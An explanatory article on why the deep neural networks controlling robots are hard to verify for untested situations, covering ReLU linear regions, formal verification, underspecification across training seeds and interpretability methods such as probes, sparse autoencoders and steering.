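# Why the deep neural networks that control robots are hard to verify for untested situations

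## What a robot's neural network computes and what it means to verify it

Many robots now choose their movements with a deep neural network, a long calculation whose constants a computer has tuned on examples. Verifying such a network means establishing in advance what it will do, including in situations where nobody has tried it. Software engineers have mathematical methods for verifying many conventional programs, but so far these methods work only in small cases for the networks that control robots. Testing the robot or studying the inside of the network also leaves gaps.

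The problem has become practical because robots are leaving the places built around them. Most working robots still repeat a single task in a factory, but *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to clean private homes, which are cluttered and differ from one another. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that people can only use a robot if they can predict its behaviour. A good average may not be enough, because a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

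In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, the network that controls its humanoid robots. Figure tested the robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes. The robots had learned these chores in other places, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026), or 56%, compared with 9% for a version that had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). A living room counted as tidy only when all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket, and a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure (腾讯科技, *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*).

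Suppose the robot enters a thirty-first home, where the bed stands in an alcove and a toy lies half under the duvet. The 56% success rate was measured over one set of homes, and it is a fair estimate of the robot's chance of success in the new home if that home resembles the others. It doesn't indicate whether the robot will pick up the toy or drag it along with the duvet. It also treats all 183 failures alike, whether the robot left a pillow out of place or a person had to step in. A better prediction requires examining the neural network that produces the robot's movements.

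### Weighted sums and ReLUs

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the result, often a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without this step, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, and the network could compute only straight-line relationships. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

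A network small enough to read in full might control the speed of a wheeled robot. Its input *x* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, and its output *y* is the forward speed in metres per second:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* − 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 3)

*y* = 0.5 *h*₁ − 0.5 *h*₂

Within one metre of an obstacle, both units output zero and the robot stands still. Between one and three metres, only *h*₁ is active, and the speed rises steadily to 1 metre per second. Beyond three metres, *h*₂ cancels any further increase. The network has seven parameters, including the output's bias, which is zero. The large networks in current robots often use smoother variants of the ReLU and add other operations, notably attention, which computes from the input how strongly each part of it should influence the others. Most of their parameters still belong to weighted sums like these.

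Training sets a network's parameters, which can number in the billions. It starts from random values or from a network already trained for another purpose. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. For robots, the examples are often demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the camera images and the movements.

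Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, give the recipe for one common variant, flow matching. They take a recorded stretch of movement *A*, draw random noise *ε*, and mix the two in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

*A*^τ = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

The network receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement *A* and noise *ε*, along with the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Training minimizes the squared difference between the network's output and *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot is operating, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in four steps to produce a movement.

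This error is measured only on the demonstrations. It contains no term for what the robot should do in a room that appears in none of them, so the robot's behavior there is a by-product of parameters that fitted the recorded cases. Because the noise is one of the inputs, the same scene can also lead to different movements on different occasions, and a full prediction for the thirty-first home would have to cover all of those movements.

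### From a function to a moving robot

In robotics, a policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. It runs in a loop in which the policy computes commands from numerical sensor readings, the motors carry them out, and the sensors then measure the world that the robot has just changed.

The policies that have attracted the most attention are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains that developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to text, and training it further to output robot actions. A good example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a backbone of 4 billion parameters that processes images and text, and a smaller "action expert" of 860 million that generates the movement. The inputs include up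 to four camera images, some earlier frames from the same cameras, the joint positions and a written instruction. The prompt also specifies how fast and how well the robot should work, and it can include an image, generated by a separate network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

π0.7 uses all this to compute 50 steps of movement at once. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so 50 steps last one second. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the steps before switching to a newly computed set, so it follows commands based on older images for up to half a second.

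Robots often use several networks together. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the common arrangement for humanoids, in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, a vision-language-action model turns its output into commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body. They removed the middle layer and let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, call ready-made skills such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. A humanoid using this system tidied a kitchen it had not encountered before. Frontier models can also issue movements directly, though *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that their reliability varies by task.

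The networks differ enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 0 in Figure's Helix 02 | 10 million | Controller for balance and coordination | Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* |
| Cosmos-Reason2 in GR00T N1.7 | 2 billion | Vision-language backbone only | Yu and colleagues |
| π0.7 | about 5 billion | Whole VLA | Ai and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Whole VLA | *An Unexpected Robot Policy* |
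| ScaleVLA | 552 billion | Vision-language backbone of a research policy | Yu and colleagues |

Yu and colleagues run only the first half of ScaleVLA's backbone, and only a fraction of that half's parameters are active for each piece of input. Which parameters are active depends on the input, so verifying the network for all inputs means accounting for every part of the half that runs. Most VLAs are still far smaller, with backbones of a few billion parameters.

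### Written rules and learned numbers

Figure reports that System 0, the smallest network in the table, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The network has about ninety parameters for each line it replaced, and it sends commands to the joints a thousand times a second. The company trained it on over 1,000 hours of human motion data, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

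Suppose a robot stumbles whenever it carries a heavy bowl. With the old code, an engineer could find the lines that place the feet, see that they ignore the load, and correct them. Someone wrote each of those lines for a reason and labelled them with names and comments, but the parameters of System 0 have no such labels. The usual remedy is more training, which can change all ten million parameters at once, including those behind behaviour that already worked.

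Nobody could keep all 109,504 lines of the old code in mind, and reading a program line by line does not prove it correct. Figure, which has a product to sell, calls the traditional scheme of separate walking and grasping controllers slow and brittle. Learned controllers took over because they do more. But in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that the growth in complexity that made these policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

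### Testing, interpretation and formal verification

There are three main ways to gain such confidence, and they answer different questions.

Testing shows what the robot did when someone tried it. The evidence is direct because the tests use real motors and real towels, but it needs proper records. When Figure released a video of a Helix 02 robot emptying a dishwasher, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* said that the company had given no error rates or number of attempts, and that it was unclear how the robot would handle a different kitchen layout.

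Interpretation is the study of which quantities a network computes internally to arrive at its output, and what those quantities correspond to in the world. This is easy to see in the seven-parameter network, where *h*₁ measures how far the obstacle is beyond the one-metre mark. In a VLA, researchers have to work it out by experiment.

Formal verification asks whether any input at all, out of a stated set, leads to an output that someone has ruled out. It requires a specification, an exact statement of which inputs are under consideration and which outputs are allowed for them. Write *N* for the network, *P* for the condition that describes the inputs, and *Q* for the condition that describes the forbidden outputs. The question is then:

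Is there an input *x* such that *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*))?

If the answer is "no", that is a proof, and it holds for every input that satisfies *P*, including the infinitely many that nobody tried. If the answer is "yes", it comes with a counterexample, a particular *x* for which the network's output is forbidden. Programs that answer such questions go by the name of verifiers. (They may also run out of time before reaching either answer, for reasons that lie in how they compute their proofs.)

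Suppose the small speed controller must keep the robot still whenever an obstacle is within one metre. Then *P* is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and *Q* is *y* > 0. For every such *x*, both *x* − 1 and *x* − 3 are zero or negative, so both ReLUs output zero and *y* is zero. The answer is "no", and the requirement holds at every distance in the range. Now suppose the controller must keep the speed at or below 0.4 metres per second whenever an obstacle is within two metres. At *x* = 2 the speed is 0.5, so the answer is "yes" and *x* = 2 is a counterexample. Every other distance in that range above 1.8 metres is also a counterexample.

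Falsification, which lies between testing and proof, is a deliberate search for a counterexample. It is good at finding faults, but as Manganaris and colleagues explain, a search that finds no counterexample provides no guarantee.

Their survey also covers specifications for behaviour over time, written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. An engineer can use these to require that an office robot keeps returning to two offices forever, never enters the conference room while it is occupied, and eventually visits the break room. These requirements can't be checked from the network alone, because the robot's position a minute from now also depends on the floor and the furniture.

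For a household robot, even writing down *P* is difficult. π0.7 receives each camera image as 602,112 numbers, three colour values for each of 448 by 448 pixels. Nobody has an exact condition on these numbers that picks out the images of a living room with toys on the floor, although it is easy to define the set of images that differ from one photograph by at most 1% in every pixel. A condition on the result, such as "the towel is folded", is about as hard to write.

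### What "untested" can mean

An untested situation differs from every test in a way that may change what the robot does. The difference can be small or fundamental, which affects how well we can predict the robot's behavior.

The mildest kind of untested situation lies between tested ones. Suppose a robot has been tested with a mug 30 and 32 centimetres from the table's edge, and the mug is now at 31. Those tests don't guarantee that a large network will behave the same way at 31, though most people would expect it to. Formal verification is in principle well suited to checking this, because a range in *P* includes every point between its ends.

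A situation can also be a new combination of familiar things. Robotics researchers call success in such cases compositional generalization, which *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes as solving new tasks by recombining known skills, objects and instructions. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 had no training episodes in which a robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but it made good progress on the task when a person talked it through steps such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato. Combinations like these don't lie on a scale, so a sweet potato in an air fryer can't be placed between a sweet potato on a plate and a bagel in a toaster.

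The situation may instead contain a new kind of object. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes to a task by whether they affect the scene's appearance, the instruction's meaning or the movement required. A different lamp in the room may change only the appearance, but a new kind of object can change all three, as when a robot that has handled only toys and bedding finds a sleeping cat on the duvet. If *P* admits every possible image, *Q* has to be a rule that makes sense for all of them, such as a cap on joint speed. *Q* then can't be "do not lift the cat", which makes sense only for images that contain a cat.

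Research papers more often sort situations by whether they were in the training data, and "unseen" in them usually means absent from that data, which is different from untested. Figure's 30 homes were unseen in this sense, but since the trials they are no longer untested. It is also hard to tell whether a task is unseen. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen ones, but they concede that their dataset is too large and varied for them to classify every task definitively. It may include a related skill under another label or as an incidental part of another task. Similar kitchen appliances did appear in their videos of people and in datasets from outside the company, so even the developers of π0.7 cannot be sure how new the air fryer was to the model.

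## How the number of parameters makes untested behaviour hard to foresee

Anyone who has a network's parameters can find out what it will do with a given input by running it. But nobody has the camera images from a home where the robot hasn't been tested, so a prediction has to cover every image that might turn up. Having many parameters makes this harder because a large network can apply an enormous number of different rules to different inputs, and because the training data usually don't determine many of its parameters. Adding parameters doesn't necessarily make a robot less predictable, though, and large networks often handle new data better than small ones.

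### One linear rule for each pattern

A ReLU network applies different linear rules to different inputs. The speed controller with two ReLUs has three rules: one for distances up to one metre, one for distances between one and three metres, and one for longer distances. Each rule corresponds to one activation pattern, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off (outputting zero). While the pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output follows a straight line. The inputs that share a pattern form a region.

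Two ReLUs have four conceivable patterns, but in this controller *h*₂ is never on while *h*₁ is off, because any distance above three metres is also above one. In general, *n* ReLUs have 2^*n* conceivable patterns.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined an early prototype of 45 small networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network takes in five numbers, which describe how the aircraft and a nearby intruder are moving, and outputs advice on whether to turn. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50 (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, 2026) and only about 13,000 parameters. Yet 300 ReLUs have 2^300 conceivable on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion patterns every second would need more than 10^73 years to check them all.

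### Why the real number is much smaller

Hardly any of those patterns can occur. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. If there are two inputs, the space is a plane and each boundary is a straight line. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the 2^3 = 8 patterns, because no point lies on the outer side of all three sides of a triangle. In general, *n* boundaries divide a space with *d* inputs into at most

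C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* boundaries out of *n*. For one layer of 50 ReLUs with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, this comes to

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

regions. The 50 ReLUs have 2^50 conceivable patterns, about 1.1 × 10^15, so at most one pattern in 475 million can occur.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains that boundaries in later layers bend wherever they meet a boundary from an earlier layer. Within one region they are still flat, so each new layer of 50 neurons can cut that region into at most 2,369,936 parts. Six layers can therefore produce at most 2,369,936^6 regions, or about 2 × 10^38. That is 52 orders of magnitude below 2^300, but still far too many to inspect.

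Trained networks seem to stay well below this ceiling too. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with random parameters, under reasonable conditions, the average number of regions grows no faster than a power of the number of ReLUs, however many layers the network has. Their rule of thumb for a network with *N* ReLUs and *d* inputs is *N*^*d*/*d*! regions. ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, which gives 300^5/120, or about 20 billion.

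To see whether training could increase the number of linear regions, researchers trained networks with 96 ReLUs and two inputs to memorize random labels, a task on which extra regions help. The rule of thumb predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the count always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. Exponential growth requires special measures, such as the method in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023), which sets the initial weights so that each additional layer doubles the number of regions.

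In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted exactly how many regions networks of the same size had within a fixed square. The networks started with about 1,150 regions. Those trained for a long time on 500 randomly labelled points ended with over 4,200, while those trained equally long on 10,000 such points ended with 41. The networks with 41 regions had failed to learn the labels, so a low count does not show that a network behaves well.

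For ACAS Xu, *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) reports an analysis that followed every split exactly over the limited range of inputs that one safety property covers. The analysis took more than 12 hours on average, and for three networks it did not finish within the 48-hour time limit. The formula above gives only the maximum number of regions. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that finding the actual number is intractable in general, even with a single hidden layer.

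A robot's policy matters mainly along the path the robot takes. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the linear regions that small policies cross while controlling simulated bodies that run, walk or swim. Across 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 ReLUs, the density of regions along the path was roughly proportional to the number of ReLUs and rose by only about 50% during training. Densities were in the same range when they used random actions to steer the body through states that training had not focused on. For a given length of path, these policies therefore had about as many separate rules in unfamiliar states as in the ones they had practised.

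Geometry rules out fewer patterns as the number of inputs grows. When a layer has no more ReLUs than the network has inputs, the sum above equals 2^*n*, and in principle every pattern can occur. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the input space of π0.7, which takes in 602,112 numbers per camera image, but nobody knows how many patterns those photographs produce. Many large networks also use smooth units instead of ReLUs, and smooth units don't divide the input space into sharp regions that can be counted.

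A network with many linear pieces can still be predictable. For example, it could trace a gentle braking curve with a thousand short straight pieces. The number of parameters also affects the number of pieces only indirectly, since a first-layer ReLU with 5,000 incoming weights has one boundary, just like a ReLU with five. But there are too many pieces to go through one at a time. By Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb, even a network as small as those in ACAS Xu has about 20 billion.

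### Two brakes that agree up to 50 metres

The other effect of size concerns where the parameters come from. Suppose an autonomous vehicle sets its brakes according to the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, in metres, with 0 for no braking and 1 for full braking. Here are two small networks that could do it:

*f*₁(*d*) = ReLU(30 − *d*)/30

*f*₂(*d*) = *f*₁(*d*) + ReLU(*d* − 50)/30

Networks *f*₁ and *f*₂ both apply full braking at 0 metres, half braking at 15, and no braking between 30 and 50. The extra ReLU in *f*₂ outputs 0 up to 50 metres, so the two networks give the same output at every distance in that range. At 80 metres, *f*₁ outputs 0, which means no braking, while *f*₂ outputs 1, which means full braking.

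If all the training examples come from distances up to 50 metres, both networks fit them equally well, and a million more examples from the same range would not change that. Tests in that range or a proof that covers 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 50 would not show a difference between the networks either, but a single example at 80 metres would.

It is easy to see what training does in such a case. Write *c* for the strength of the extra ReLU:

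*f*(*d*) = *f*₁(*d*) + *c* · ReLU(*d* − 50)/30

Setting *c* = 0 gives *f*₁, and *c* = 1 gives *f*₂. At distances up to 50 metres *c* has no effect on the error, so training leaves it at the random value it started with. Repeating the training with a different seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, produces a vehicle that behaves identically in every test below 50 metres but differently at 80 metres.

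In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They point out that this is bound to be the case when there are more parameters than data points, just as the single equation *x* + *y* = 10 can't determine both *x* and *y*.

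Even in a very small model, different parameter values can fit the same data but lead to different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. A disease with *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 4 starts out just like one with *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 10. They show two pairs of values that fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. This ambiguity can be greater in a large network, but it arises because the data do not cover the situation in question.

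### Training the same network again

D'Amour and colleagues also measured how much the seed matters in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images. Then they tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

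| Test | ResNet-50: accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. The spread between the ResNets' scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs, and a copy's score on ordinary ones was little help in predicting how it would do. Copies with equal scores also gave different answers to the same photographs. On average, two ResNets disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

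For BiT these figures were 6% and 25%, so the larger network was more consistent. The comparison is somewhat biased in BiT's favour, because its 30 copies shared the first stage of training and differed only in the last. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more parameters simply mean more arbitrary behaviour.

Later experiments found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model built around a 2-billion-parameter language model six times, each with a different random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The version that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on the others. For a model four times as large, the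 spread was 2.66 points, though the researchers tested only three seeds. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied sources, reduced the seed's effect on error gaps between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

The evidence for robots is more mixed, partly because trials on a real arm are noisy. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), researchers trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with four seeds on the same 200 demonstrations. The four versions' errors in predicting held-out movements differed by about 1%. On the real arm, one version started moving in all ten trials, and the others in six, three and two.

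Ten trials is a small sample. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers tested the same trained policies twice on the same object placements, and the outcome changed at 40 of 120 placements. The differences between the SmolVLA versions were larger than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.04), but those between versions of another policy, ACT, were not.

The average success rate over many tasks can vary little between training runs even when success rates on individual tasks vary a lot. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) reports results for robot policies with four different image-processing networks, each trained with three seeds. The average success rate over twelve tasks had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.2 to 1.7 points. *TAVIS* (2026) reports retraining a policy based on π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and concludes that a 22.9-point difference in its main results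 was due to one training run, not the task.

*WorldToken* (2026) compares 25 pairs of policies that differed only in their random seed. In half of the pairs, the success rates were within 2% of each other in relative terms, but in the most extreme pair they differed by 25%. Within a pair, the errors in predicting recorded movements never differed by more than 2.3%. So retraining a robot's network usually results in a similar success rate but occasionally in a rather different one, and the prediction error is little help in telling which it will be.

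### Why larger networks often generalize better

Researchers have observed that a model's error on new data can fall, rise, and then fall again as the model gains parameters. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes this second fall, which can occur when parameters are added to a model already large enough to fit its training data perfectly. The largest models may end up better than the small ones. Older statistical theory predicted only the first fall and the rise, which gave a clear reason to distrust large models. It held that extra parameters first help a model capture more of the real pattern, but eventually lead it to fit accidents in the training data.

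In double descent, a model's error on new data rises as the number of parameters approaches the minimum needed to fit the training data, then falls again as more are added. Belkin and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that it was known about three decades earlier and also appears in linear models. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data has essentially one way to do so, even if that fit is contorted. A much larger model has many ways, and training can arrive at a smooth one. This can be proved for simple models. If the model's output depends linearly on the trained weights and these start at zero, gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error used in training, ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

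In the braking example, *c* would then start at zero and stay there, which gives *f*₁. Engineers can get the same result with weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. No data beyond 50 metres constrains *c*, which makes *f*₂ possible but also lets weight decay shrink *c* until the extra ReLU has no effect.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language and image models with ordinary training methods, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a model's complexity. But the absence of double descent gives little support to the older view, since the error in those studies mostly falls as the models grow.

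The broader explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions when complicated ones would fit the data equally well. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reviews evidence that this tendency comes largely from how networks are built, including their use of ReLUs, because it already appears in untrained networks. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines how much of this tendency remains visible after training, which is still an open question.

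Simplicity bias helps predict a network's behaviour. Someone who knows only that a network fits the braking data up to 50 metres should consider *f*₁ more likely than *f*₂. But the simple function may be the wrong one, because braking at 80 metres could be right for a heavy lorry on a wet road.

Phillip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, gives a more realistic example in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Suppose engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The car may learn to recognize orange shirts instead of people. Recognizing the colour is simpler and works during training, but it fails when someone walks past in a grey coat. Retraining with other random seeds might not expose the problem, because every copy could learn the same shortcut.

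Another limit to the case for large networks is that double descent concerns new data from the same source as the training data, which for a household robot means homes much like those it learned in. D'Amour and colleagues analysed what can happen when the source changes, using a simplified network with random, fixed weights in its first layer. Two such networks with different random weights had practically the same error on ordinary data, but a particular small shift of the inputs roughly tripled the error of one and barely affected the other. Which shift was harmful depended on the random weights.

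### Good behaviour and foreseeable behaviour

Anyone who reads the formula of the braking network *f*₂, which has seven parameters, can see that it will brake for no good reason at 80 metres. A network with billions of parameters, trained on a great deal of driving, is more likely to respond sensibly there, but nobody can confirm this by reading its formula.

More parameters make a robot less predictable only in the sense that its behaviour is harder to inspect and verify. Additional units and inputs multiply the cases to check, and Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. On data like the training data, however, a larger network often performs more reliably.

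Underspecification does not fit either version well. Spare parameters make it more likely, but two parameters are enough to produce it, and training can resolve it by settling on a simple function that is wrong. The size of the network is a weaker clue to how the robot will behave in the thirty-first home than whether its training data included anything like a toy half hidden under a duvet.

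## What reading a network's internals can predict

The formula of the braking network *f*₂ was enough to predict its unwanted braking at 80 metres. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also hope to predict what large networks will do with new inputs, by working out how the networks compute their outputs. Most of them record activations, the numbers that the units output while the network runs, and look for patterns in them instead of starting from the formula.

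### Three features in two numbers

A single activation rarely has a single meaning. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. Each quantity is therefore spread over several units (a distributed representation), and each unit helps represent many quantities (superposition).

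Imagine a layer of two units that must keep track of three features: a mug in view, a closed gripper and a person nearby. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

mug: (1, 0)

closed gripper: (−0.5, 0.87)

person: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only a person is present, this gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the person and −0.5 for each of the other features, which the ReLU turns into zero. Two units can therefore store three features without error if only one is present at a time.

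The first unit has no single meaning, because −0.5 can stand for a closed gripper or a person. Features also interfere with each other when they occur together. A mug and a closed gripper together give (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer reads each of them at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same values as for an empty scene. Training would do little to correct this if the three almost never occur together in the examples. In a home where they do, the rest of this network would receive no information about the person.

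### Four ways of looking inside

A saliency map shows how much each pixel in one image affects one output, such as how far the gripper will move to the left. A computer calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the most influential pixels appear brightest. In a ReLU network, the calculated values are the slopes of the linear rule that applies to that image, so they give no information about the rules for other images. For example, *f*₁ and *f*₂ both have a slope of zero at 40 metres.

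Researchers train a linear probe on activations from many moments, each with a label such as "gripper closed" or "gripper open". They fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label, then measure its accuracy on new recordings. In the two-unit layer, a probe for the person would have roughly the direction (−0.5, −0.87).

A probe's high accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes on the late layers of five VLAs, and the probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, completed a task in 29 of 30 trials when told *not* to do it.

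A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in a list of activations *x* and computes the strengths *α*₁, *α*₂, … of a large number of features, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*α*₁ + *α*₂ + …)

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and *λ* sets how heavily the total strength counts. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. For the two-unit layer, an autoencoder with three features would ideally recover the three directions. It doesn't provide names for them, so a person or a program has to work out what each feature means from the moments when it is active. For one layer of OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

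In an intervention, researchers change some activations while the network is running and observe how the action changes. They may set a feature to zero, hold it at a high value, or replace a whole layer's activations with ones recorded elsewhere. They call this steering when the aim is to produce a particular behaviour. Interventions can show whether the network uses what a probe or an autoencoder has found. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used linear probes to read features and small linear corrections to control them. Grant and colleagues report that this method changed how a real robot running π0.5 grasped and which object it chose.

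Probes and autoencoders can learn only from recorded activations. If every recording of *f*₂ comes from distances below 50 metres, the extra unit outputs zero in all of them, and neither method will find it. The parameters still define the unit, but nobody knows where to look for such a unit in a network with billions of parameters.

### Steering with words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) were the first to interpret and steer VLAs in this way. Because a VLA's backbone began as a model that outputs text, they could translate many of its internal units into the words each unit makes more likely. They selected units whose words related to speed or height and forced those units on.

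The experiment tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop chores, with ten runs per task for each setting. Forcing 10 or 20 "fast" units on moved the gripper 28% further on average than forcing "slow" ones on. Depending on the settings, the effect ranged from slightly negative to 1.4 standard deviations.

The researchers also used a real UR5 arm controlled by the 3-billion-parameter model π0-FAST, which they had first trained on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. Over ten runs each, steering with the "low" units led to the lowest carrying height and steering with the "slow" units to the smallest movements, while the "high" and "fast" units made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, which the researchers compared with the commands the steered network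 would have sent.

The units' names came from the model's vocabulary, not from watching the robot, so they could be used to predict how its movement would change. Half of these predictions came true on the real arm. Häon and colleagues suggest that the others may have failed because the arm's normal movement already counted as high and fast. They also found that a unit's meaning can shift between tasks and between models, so it is risky to rely on its name in a new setting.

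### Memorized scenes and general features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, asked how many features have a meaning that applies beyond particular recordings. They called a feature memorized if it is active mainly in one recorded scene or a few similar ones. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. In the layers they studied in π0.5's backbone, it classed 97% of features as memorized after fine-tuning on LIBERO and 89% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection with 1,545 tasks. For OpenVLA, it classed over 99% as memorized. Such features do little to help predict what a robot will do in a new home.

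The general features were more informative. One was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers strengthened this feature in simulation, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up, in all three tasks they tried. Strengthening a feature associated with carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run it pushed the basket out of the way.

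Ahmed and colleagues argue that general features are rare in these results partly because of the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over each camera frame and its instruction before fitting the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues kept the activations separate, named the features by a fixed rule and then checked the names on recordings not used to choose them. For example, a feature kept the name "gripper about to close" only if the gripper was about to close at least 90% of the times the feature fired in the new recordings.

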